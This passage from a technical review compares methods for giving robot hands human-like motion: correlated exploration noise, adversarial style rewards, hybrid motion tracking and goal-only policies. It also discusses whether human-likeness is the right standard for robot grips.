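Here $\Delta z_t$ is an offset the policy learns by imitation from camera images, $\rho_t$ is a correction it later learns by reinforcement learning on the robot, and $s$ limits the size of the correction. If the offset and correction are both zero, the hand continues its recent motion much as it did in the demonstrations.

A random change on the map moves the fingers in a coordinated way, so exploration is less likely to make one finger lose contact with the object. The decoder can produce only a two-dimensional set of postures, however long reinforcement learning continues. This limits posture more than speed, because a large jump on the map can still move the fingers abruptly.

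The researchers tested which parts of the scheme matter. Each figure below averages four tasks, with 20 attempts per task:

| Hand control | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56% | 99% |
| Larger map | 31% | 55% |
| No encoder for recent motion | 40% | 74% |
| Direct control of each joint | 5% | 4% |

Compressing the commands isn't enough on its own. The researchers also tried commands along two principal components of the demonstrated hand postures. With these commands, imitation worked better than with direct joint control on all four tasks, but exploration could still break contact. A version that chose from 16 discrete hand commands often switched between similar ones, which made the hand jitter.

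*LAMP* reports no measure of human-likeness. Its closest substitute is a measure of exploration, which compares random changes of the same size under different control schemes. It divides the increase in distance to the nearest demonstrated posture by the size of the change. A value near 0 means the hand mostly stays among demonstrated postures, and a value near 1 means it moves directly away from them. *LAMP* had the lowest value on most tasks, but the measure doesn't apply to the final motion. The demonstrators also controlled the robot through a glove, so the recorded postures may not be entirely natural.

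The experiments also don't show that the prior helps with tasks outside its recordings, because the researchers trained a separate prior for each task, using 20 to 50 demonstrations of that task. Two numbers may be enough for grasping a bottle or pinching a tissue, but turning a pen between the fingers would probably need more.

### Correlating the exploration noise

*EigenDEXplore* tests whether a prior has to restrict commands. It compares four ways of controlling a robot hand, two of which use human synergies in the commands. In the table, $a$ is the policy's command for each joint, $b$ is its command for each human-derived component, and the matrix $E$ contains the components. The vectors $\eta$ and $\xi$ are independent random noise, scaled by $\sigma$ and $s$.

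| Control scheme | Target sent to the joints |
|---|---|
| Joint commands | $a + \sigma\odot\eta$ |
| Component commands | $E^\top(b + s\odot\xi)$ |
| Both kinds of command | $a + \sigma\odot\eta + E^\top(b + s\odot\xi)$ |
| EigenDEXplore | $a + \sigma\odot\eta + E^\top(s\odot\xi)$ |

With EigenDEXplore, the policy still commands every joint separately. Human data only shapes the noise, which has a covariance of

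$$\Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(\sigma^2) + E^\top\operatorname{diag}(s^2)\,E$$

The first part is ordinary independent noise, and the second makes joints vary together as they do in people. At the start of training, each part supplies half of the total variance, and the total is the same as with ordinary joint commands. The program can later adjust both parts. After training, the robot runs without noise and no longer needs the components.

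The main tests used two existing simulations: SimToolReal, in which an arm and a 22-joint Sharpa hand move tools through a series of target poses, and *DeXtreme*'s cube-turning task. The score is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row. With the same amount of training, EigenDEXplore averaged 10.6 on the tool task and 12.3 on the cube task, compared with 7.9 and 8.8 for ordinary joint commands.

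Component commands helped with tools at first, when positioning within six centimetres and 50 degrees of the target was enough, but this advantage faded as the tolerance tightened. The policy also did poorly on the cube task, where it could move the hand's 16 joints in only ten independent ways. Turning a large cube requires finger positions that may be rare in the human recordings, and commands restricted to common human movements can't produce them.

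Combining both kinds of command removed the restriction but did slightly worse than EigenDEXplore. In a longer training run on the tool task, the combination reached 12.0 targets in a row, compared with 14.1 for EigenDEXplore and 4.9 for ordinary joint commands. The researchers ran each method only once because each run took about a week. Even so, the results across the experiments support their conclusion that the benefit comes mainly from correlated exploration and that restricting commands can hurt performance.

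The correlations also have to resemble human ones. The researchers tested this with SPIDER, a program that improves a sequence of joint targets directly instead of training a policy. Replacing the human components with random directions of the same variance gave worse results than independent noise, as did using only the components that explained half of the human variation. The best setting retained 90 per cent of the variation and added independent noise. It reduced SPIDER's tracking error score by about a quarter compared with independent noise alone.

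The benefit was much smaller when the reward already guided the hand. In another simulation, two hands moved a box or a notebook along a demonstrated path. EigenDEXplore and joint commands performed about equally in most settings when there were extra rewards for hand motion and contact, and artificial forces moved the object at first. When only the object's path earned a reward, EigenDEXplore raised the tracking score for the box with Allegro hands from 0.46 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Either extra reward terms or better exploration can apparently help a policy find useful finger movements.

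*EigenDEXplore* does not measure human-likeness, but it describes how two policies gripped tools on a physical robot. The policy trained with independent noise usually pinched a tool awkwardly, with the pad of the middle finger on one side and the backs of the two neighbouring fingers on the other. This grip often slipped, and the robot struggled to turn the tool in its hand. The policy trained with correlated noise used the pads of the thumb, index and middle fingers, with the side of the ring finger as support. Across four tasks, it reached 82 per cent of the target poses on average, compared with 33 per cent for the other policy.

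### Rewarding motion that resembles recordings

A motion prior built into the exploration noise has no direct influence after training ends, and the policy may later find an unnatural grip that earns a higher reward. Adding the prior to the reward function increases the reward for human-like motion throughout training.

The best-known method of this kind is the adversarial motion prior, which *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes in its original form. A neural network called a discriminator looks at short stretches of motion $x$ and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that each came from a recording instead of the policy. It learns by minimising

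$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{recordings}}\left[\ln D(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{policy}}\left[\ln(1-D(x))\right]$$

The policy receives a style reward in addition to its task reward. The style reward rises with $D(x)$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the motion came from a recording. One common form is $-\ln(1-D(x))$, which gives 0.11 when $D(x)$ is 0.1 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences between the policy's motion and the recordings.

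Unlike motion tracking, an adversarial prior only requires the hand's movements to resemble those in the dataset, so the policy can combine them in a new order to complete a task that nobody demonstrated. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) uses this method for tool manipulation, adding a style reward to the task reward.

*Enforcing Human-like Kinematics in Dexterous Piano Playing via Adversarial Posture Regularization* (2026) applies a learned motion prior to robot hands that play the piano. A single discriminator for both hands compares their step-to-step changes in posture with those of pianists recorded by a virtual reality headset. The headset's hand tracking is jittery, but the discriminator learns from the overall distribution of movements, so an error in one frame matters less than it would if the robot had to follow the recordings frame by frame.

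The discriminator's score isn't an independent measure of naturalness, because the policy is trained to raise it. If the discriminator's input covers only the hand, the score also doesn't reflect whether a human-like grasp suits the object. Designers still have to balance the style reward against the task, as they do with smoothness penalties.

Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, include the object in the prior. They train a network on recordings of people handling objects to predict the next positions of the hand and the object from their previous ten positions. Given a new scene, the network predicts a whole movement step by step. They retarget the predicted hand motion to the robot and reward a policy for following the predicted motions of both the hand and the object.

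The policy succeeded in 86 per cent of simulated grasps with five objects that were not in the prior's recordings. When a simple reward for reaching the object replaced the predictions, the success rate was 42 per cent. On physical robots, the rates were 80 and 40 per cent. These results are better evidence than *LAMP*'s that a prior can help beyond its own recordings, at least with new objects.

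However, the reward gives little weight to the fingers. Matching the predicted finger joints adds at most 0.1 per step, while matching the object's position and orientation adds up to 2 and completing the task adds 15. Hong and Zhang report no measure of human-likeness, and their results mainly show that a robot can learn from human data where the object and wrist should go. In the earlier system by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the prior came from 339 recordings and covered only the wrist.

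### Tracking a clip while practising new goals

*Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines motion tracking with ordinary goal-reaching in a system called AdaDex. AdaDex needs only one recording of a few seconds for each skill, so its prior is much narrower than one learned from a large dataset of hand motion. The aim is to keep the person's way of handling the object when the robot has to move it somewhere new.

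Training runs thousands of tracking and generalisation simulations in parallel to train a single policy. In the tracking simulations, the goals come from the human clip, and the reward depends on how closely the object, wrist and fingers follow it. An attempt ends if they stray too far. In the generalisation simulations, the program moves the starting positions and goals away from the clip. The policy receives a reward of 20 each time the object reaches a goal and 50 for the last one. The reward also includes some guidance for the wrist, but nothing for finger posture.

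The joint objective is

$$J(\theta) = p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{track}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t^{\text{track}}\right] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t^{\text{gen}}\right]$$

where $p$ is the share of tracking simulations. Training starts with $p=1$, so the policy first learns to reproduce the clip. It then continues with $p=0.5$.

In both types of simulation, the policy receives the state of the hand and object and the next target poses for the wrist and object, but never the human finger positions. A finger movement learned from the clip can therefore carry over to new goals, and the tracking simulations keep reinforcing it. But in situations far from the clip, nothing directly rewards human-like finger movement, so how natural the motion remains depends on how well the neural network generalises.

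Kuang and colleagues tested AdaDex with a simulated 22-joint hand and 12 objects, including a hammer, a teapot and a stapler. They trained one policy per object, each on a single clip. They measured progress as the share of a recording that the hand completed before the object was more than five centimetres or 20 degrees off course. In the random-goal test, the hand had to move the object to ten new poses in a row.

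| Method | Progress, training clip | Progress, new recordings | Random goals reached | All ten goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaDex | 96.7% | 80.0% | 51.8% | 27.1% |
| Tracking simulations only | 97.5% | 31.8% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Generalisation simulations only | 8.5% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| SimToolReal (goal-reaching) | 9.7% | 13.7% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| ManipTrans (tracking) | 35.2% | 7.3% | 1.7% | 0% |

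The second and third rows are ablations, versions of AdaDex with one part removed. Tracking alone reproduced the training clip slightly better than the full method, but it adapted poorly to other recordings of the same object. Generalisation alone hardly learned to handle objects. On the training clips, its wrist stayed within 3.7 centimetres of the person's on average, because the reward included the wrist, but the object was 34 centimetres from where it should have been.

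The goal-reaching baseline, SimToolReal, learned without human finger motion. Kuang and colleagues describe its grasps as unnatural and unsuited to using the objects, and show examples in pictures. SimToolReal had particular trouble with objects that lacked the long, thin shape of the tools in its original training. Yet it reached all ten random goals slightly more often than AdaDex, so the unnatural grasps didn't always prevent it from moving objects to their goals.

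This comparison is less direct than the ablations because SimToolReal used a different hand attached to a robot arm, while AdaDex controlled a floating hand. The researchers also continued training an existing SimToolReal policy instead of starting from scratch. The difference in motion may therefore come partly from the hardware model or the earlier training.

AdaDex has no human-likeness score either. Kuang and colleagues rely on pictures and on the wrist's distance from the human recording. On new recordings, AdaDex's wrist orientation differed from the person's by 73 degrees on average, compared with 11 degrees on the training clips, possibly because the people in the new recordings held the objects differently and the policy kept the grip from its training clip. A large wrist error therefore doesn't show that the motion was unnatural, and wrist error doesn't measure how the fingers moved.

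The team also ran AdaDex on a physical arm and hand, where it gripped a thin hammer, poured from a cup and turned a cube, but reported no success rates. In simulation, an AI coding agent supplied target poses for longer tasks such as hammering two nails and drawing on a whiteboard. Each object and clip still needs its own policy, which takes about two to four days to train on one graphics processor.

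### Does the reward or the search cause odd grips?

Kuang and colleagues attribute unnatural grasps mainly to the reward. They argue that if the reward specifies only where an object should end up, the policy may grasp a hammer by its head. The hardware comparison in *EigenDEXplore* suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Its two tool policies were trained with the same reward and the same kind of commands, and differed only in their exploration noise. The policy with the more conventional grip also reached more targets, so the reward already favoured that grip. The policy trained with independent noise used a more awkward grip, apparently because its exploration did not find the conventional one.

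This is the clearest support so far for the explanation that the optimizer stopped at a poor solution. But it rests on one long training run per method, and the researchers knew which policy produced each grip when they judged it. They also let the Sharpa hand spread its fingers across their full range, which the original SimToolReal had restricted. The wider range may have made awkward grips easier to find.

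The AffordDex results suggest that the reward, more than poor exploration, causes unnatural motion. Adding imitation to UniDexGrasp++ greatly improved Gemini's rating of how human its motion looked but barely changed its success rate. Better exploration might have led to a human-like grasp here too, but the task reward did little to favor one.

The difference may come from what the tasks require. Lifting an object only requires holding on to it, which many odd grips can do. Turning a tool within the hand requires a grip that the fingers can adjust, so a bad grip lowers the reward. If this explanation is right, human-correlated noise should improve the motion more in Adroit's pen and hammer tasks than in relocation. Retraining on all three tasks with the original shaped rewards, changing only the noise, would test this. Comparing the returns as well as the motion would show whether there were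 better solutions than those the 2017 policies learned.

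## Whether human-like motion is the right standard for a robot hand

Demonstrations, retargeting and motion priors all treat human movement as the model for a robot hand. The main practical reason is that people designed most of the objects it will handle for their own hands. Pei lists tools, containers, fasteners, cables, keyboards and laboratory glassware as designed around five fingers, an opposable thumb and a sense of touch. A hammer's handle fits a human grip and swing, so the way a person holds the hammer is a good first guess at how to use it.

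### A hammer held by its head

Kuang, Wang and colleagues point out in their work on AdaDex that a policy rewarded only for moving a hammer to a target pose might grab it by the head or pinch it halfway along the shaft. Either grip can earn the full reward, but neither is well suited to driving a nail.

A rough calculation shows how much the grip matters. Suppose the wrist swings a hammer at $\omega = 10$ radians per second, the head has a mass $m$ of 0.3 kilograms, and the hand holds the handle at a distance $L$ from the head. The head then hits the nail with a kinetic energy of

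$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m(\omega L)^2$$

The hammer's energy is 0.94 joules when the hand is 25 centimetres from the hammer's head, and 0.04 joules when it is 5 centimetres away. In the Adroit task, friction can resist the nail's motion with up to 15 newtons. If all of the hammer's energy went into the nail, one blow would drive it 6.3 centimetres in the first case and 2.5 millimetres in the second.

This is a good argument for grips that suit the next step, but such grips don't have to look human. The Adroit hammer reward depends on how far the nail goes in, and policies trained with it succeeded despite some odd grips. A designer who knows what the object is for can reward that use directly. The right grip also changes with the purpose, since a person handing someone a hammer may well hold it by the head.

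Copying people is more valuable when the designer doesn't know what the robot will need to do next. Someone who picks up a mug by its handle can go on to drink from it, pour from it or hang it on a hook. A robot that copies the grasp keeps these options without needing a reward term for each one.

### Robustness, predictability and wear

Human strategies may also cope better with changes in the object. Rajeswaran and colleagues argue that people have robust mental models of how to do these tasks but struggle to write them as a reward formula. They blame this difficulty for the odd motions and brittleness of the policies they trained on reward alone.

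People near a robot may find human-like motion easier to predict and more acceptable. If a hand reaches for a mug's handle in the usual way, an onlooker can guess that it is about to lift the mug. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it from robot hands. Rajeswaran and colleagues call one finger position socially unacceptable in a caption, and Zhu and colleagues describe their DAPG motions as legible to humans, but neither team tested these judgments with observers. A simple test would be to stop videos of the hand just before contact and ask viewers what it will do next. A policy could score well on this test without looking human, for instance by always approaching objects slowly and from the same side.

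The claim that human-like motion spares the hardware is weaker. Smooth movement and moderate forces reduce wear, but a designer can aim for both without human data, as *DeXtreme* does with its filters.

Pei cites a result from Liber-0, a robot-learning project, in which a more human-like robot benefited more from the same human recordings. This gives engineers a reason to build human-like hands and makes imitation more attractive on hands that already resemble a person's.

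### When the robot's body favours another movement

A robot hand can have stronger fingers than a human hand, stiffer joints, and harder, less sensitive skin. The best movement for it may therefore differ from the human one, even for the same object and task.

The policy in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) learned precision grasps, in which the fingertips hold the object, without demonstrations. Unlike people, it tended to use the little finger for these grasps. The robot's little finger has an extra joint that probably helps it meet the thumb, so the policy seems to have adapted a human type of grasp to the robot's hand. A reward for matching human finger positions would have penalized this.

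Imitating human motion can also impose human limits on a robot hand. Pei describes the Awiwi hand from DLR, the German aerospace centre, which was designed around the functions of the human hand instead of its anatomy. Its elastic drive stores energy and moves the fingers at up to about 3,500 degrees per second, fast enough to bend a joint by 90 degrees in 26 milliseconds. A policy that had to match human timing could not move such a hand faster than a person moves their own.

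Human data can hurt performance in larger training mixtures too. According to Pei, the DexWild project got worse results with a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data than with a 2:1 ratio. This suggests that the robot also needs to learn from data collected on its own body, though it isn't evidence against using human data, since both mixtures were mostly human data.

Researchers often test a robot hand by checking whether it can form all 33 grasps in a standard classification of human grasps. Pei notes that cheap hands now do this routinely, so the test no longer separates good designs from poor ones, and suggests fingertip force as a more informative measure.

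### Policies that only move the object to a goal

If human finger motion were essential, policies trained without it should fail on real tools. Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, trained one policy in simulation to move a large variety of randomly generated objects, each made of a simple handle and head, to random poses. They then ran it on a physical arm with a 22-joint Sharpa hand, using tools it had never encountered. A video of a person using the tool supplied the target poses for the tool, but nothing about the fingers. With the coefficients that they list, the reward is

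$$\begin{aligned} r = {} & -0.03\lVert\dot q_{\text{arm}}\rVert_1 - 0.003\lVert\dot q_{\text{hand}}\rVert_1 + 50\max(f^*-f,\,0) + r_{\text{lift}} \\ & + \mathbf{1}[\text{lifted}]\left(200\max(d^*-d,\,0) + 1000\cdot\mathbf{1}[d<\epsilon]\right) \end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ stands for the sum of the absolute joint speeds. Here $f$ is the average distance from the fingertips to the object, and $d$ is the distance from the object to its goal pose. The starred versions are the smallest values so far. The policy therefore earns a distance reward only when it reduces that distance below its previous minimum, so it gains nothing by hovering near the object or moving back and forth. The term $r_{\text{lift}}$ rewards the initial lift.

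The approach term and the speed penalty both involve the fingers, but neither describes a human posture. Kedia and colleagues added the speed penalty partly to reduce wear, and it is small. If all 22 hand joints turn at 1 radian per second, the penalty is about 4 per second, while reaching a goal gives a reward of 1,000.

Some human knowledge about tools also enters the system through the policy's input, which includes a box marking the part of the tool to hold, such as the handle. The box makes the policy less likely to grip a hammer by the head, but it doesn't specify how the fingers should close.

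The physical robot made 120 attempts at 24 tasks. Progress is the share of target poses that the tool reached to within two centimetres. The averages and counts below come from the results that Kedia and colleagues list for each attempt:

| Tool | Average progress | Attempts that reached every pose |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Hammer | 89% | 13 of 20 |
| Marker | 79% | 14 of 20 |
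| Spatula | 76% | 9 of 20 |
| Brush | 74% | 10 of 20 |
| Screwdriver | 58% | 4 of 20 |
| All tools | 79% | 70 of 120 |

Losing track of the tool's position was the most common cause of failure, at 44 per cent. Drops accounted for another 35 per cent, mostly with heavy tools, and only 4 per cent were failures to grasp the tool. A better grip might have prevented some of the drops, but it would not have improved the cameras' tracking of the tool.

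These results don't fully resolve the objection about the hammer's head, because a robot can move a hammer through the right poses without driving a nail. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the tool will have its intended effect, especially when the task involves large forces. A grip strong enough to swing a hammer through the air may slip on impact. Counting driven nails or clean patches of whiteboard would test the grip better.

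*Dex4D* (Kuang, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar policy on 3,200 objects for the LEAP hand, which has four thick fingers. The system generates a video of the task and extracts the object's path. The policy then moves the real object along that path. On the physical robot, it succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts: 14 of 20 at lifting a toy, 13 of 20 at putting meat in a bowl, 10 of 20 at putting broccoli on a plate and 8 of 20 at pouring.

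The *Dex4D* reward has more finger terms than SimToolReal's. In the first two stages of training, a penalty grows with each finger's distance from the object, and the reward for approaching the goal applies only while the fingers and palm are close to it. Throughout training, another penalty discourages curled fingers:

$$-0.001\,w\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of joint angles, and the weight $w$ rises from 1 to 10 in the last stage. If all 16 finger joints bend by 1 radian, the final penalty is 0.16 per step, while the reward for holding the object at its goal is about 16. The term slightly favours straighter fingers, whereas a person bends their fingers to hold a cup.

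Three of the comparison methods in *Dex4D* are informative because they used its policy to grasp the object and differed in what happened afterwards:

| Control after the grasp | Success in simulation | Success on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| *Dex4D* policy | 60% | 45 of 80 |
| Fingers stay still, arm corrects its path | 44% | 24 of 80 |
| Fingers stay still, arm follows a fixed plan | 35% | not tested |
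| Arm and hand copy the motion in a generated video | 14% | 22 of 80 |

Copied hand motion did worse in simulation than keeping the fingers still, even when neither method reacted to errors. The copied arm motion may explain part of this difference, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the finger motion. Similarly, when Kedia and colleagues copied a person's hand motion from a video without further learning, the robot could not pick up a brush. Both tests show that human-like positions are not enough without the right contact forces. They are weaker evidence about methods such as REGRIND, which start from human motion and then learn the forces.

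The *Dex4D* policy also learned some finger skills without human examples. It turned objects in the hand while the arm stayed still, and when an object fell on the table, it pushed and flicked it towards the goal with a finger. Kuang, Park and colleagues left out human grasping data partly because the LEAP hand differs so much from a human hand. They still expect such data to give finer fingertip control on thinner, more human-like hands, which fits the Liber-0 result.

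### Does human-likeness make a grip more robust?

The 2018 argument for demonstrations links natural motion with robustness because the relocation policy trained with DAPG had both. But the two could have separate causes, since a human-like posture doesn't guarantee a grip strong enough for a heavier ball.

The stronger grip, and the safety margin it gives the policy, might even have come from how the demonstrations were recorded. The demonstrators wore gloves and could not feel the virtual ball, so their fingers could close further than a solid ball would allow. If they did, the recorded target angles would put the fingers inside the ball, and Adroit's position-controlled joints would press them hard against its surface. Rajeswaran and colleagues don't report grip forces, so this is a guess, but replaying the demonstrations in the simulator would settle it.

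Varied training can make a policy robust without human finger motion. In simulation, Kedia and colleagues compared their general policy with specialists, each trained on one tool and one path. The general policy did about as well as the specialists on their own tools and paths. When the tool or the path changed, the specialists' progress dropped sharply, while the general policy still did well. None of these policies learned from human finger motion, so human-likeness can't explain the difference.

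The choice of grip still matters when a policy trains on varied objects. The two tool policies in *EigenDEXplore* trained on the same varied objects with the same reward, but the one with the more conventional grip did much better on the physical robot. The human-derived noise may have improved more than the grip, since it changed how the hand explored throughout training.

To separate human-likeness from the other causes, an experiment would have to change the style of the demonstrations and the variety of the training separately. The relocation task is a good place to do it, because Rajeswaran and colleagues tested robustness there. The experiment needs four groups of DAPG policies:

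| | One training ball | Many training balls |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | group A | group B |
| Reliable but odd demonstrations | group C | group D |

The odd demonstrations could come from policies trained by reinforcement learning on many balls. Viewers who don't know where the demonstrations came from would pick the ones that look least human. Both sets of demonstrations should have the same success rate, duration and range of starting positions. All four groups should use the same sparse reward and number of updates. The test would use balls with sizes and masses that none of the policies had been trained on.

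If the human strategies make the policies robust, A should beat C. If variety is enough on its own, B and D should do equally well. Even if A wins, the cause could be posture or grip force, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with demonstrations that use equal grip force. If A's advantage then disappears, it came from grip force rather than from the human-like appearance of the motion.

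The number of training runs matters more than the number of test attempts, because one unlucky run can shift a group's average. If success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, ten runs per group would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. If each policy took about 50 iterations, as in the 2017 study, the 40 runs would need about 400,000 simulated attempts, fewer than three of that study's reward-only relocation runs combined.

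### Three aims behind the word "natural"

Researchers often use "natural" for three different qualities: looking human, being safe for the hardware and leaving the object ready to use. Rajeswaran and colleagues, for instance, ask in a single question whether the movements are safe for a physical hand and whether they are elegant, nimble and human-like. A hand can have any two of these qualities without the remaining one:

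| Motion | Looks human | Spares the hardware | Leaves the object usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading the fingers widely around a large handle | yes | not always | yes |
| Lifting a hammer gently by its head before driving a nail | yes | yes | no |
| Holding a small part between thumb and little finger | no | yes | yes |

A person can spread their fingers without harm, but the Sharpa hand's fingers can damage each other when they collide. Kedia and colleagues therefore let the policy use only part of the fingers' sideways range of motion, which protects the hardware by ruling out some postures that a person could form.

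In the hammer example, the fingers look normal and motor effort is low, but the robot has to change its grip before it can strike. A measure of posture can miss this problem because people do sometimes pick up a hammer this way. In the small-part example, a human-likeness score would penalise a grip that may be the best one for a hand with an extra joint in its little finger.

Each aim needs its own test. Viewers can judge whether a motion looks human, while motor currents, joint speeds and collisions show whether it is safe for the hand. To test whether the grasp leaves the object usable, researchers could stop the policy after the grasp and have a separately trained policy hammer or pour from there. The second policy's success rate would measure the quality of the grasp without anyone having to define a good grasp in advance.

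Appearance hardly matters for a hand that works behind a factory fence, which should be judged by the tests for wear and usability. Pei warns that completing a task doesn't prove that the robot handled it correctly, and proposes that evaluations also record force, precision, damage, delays and how often a person had to intervene. If a factory hand passes all of these tests, an unnatural finger posture is acceptable. In a kitchen or a hospital, where people have to anticipate what the hand will do, appearance may also belong among the requirements, but observers should test it directly.
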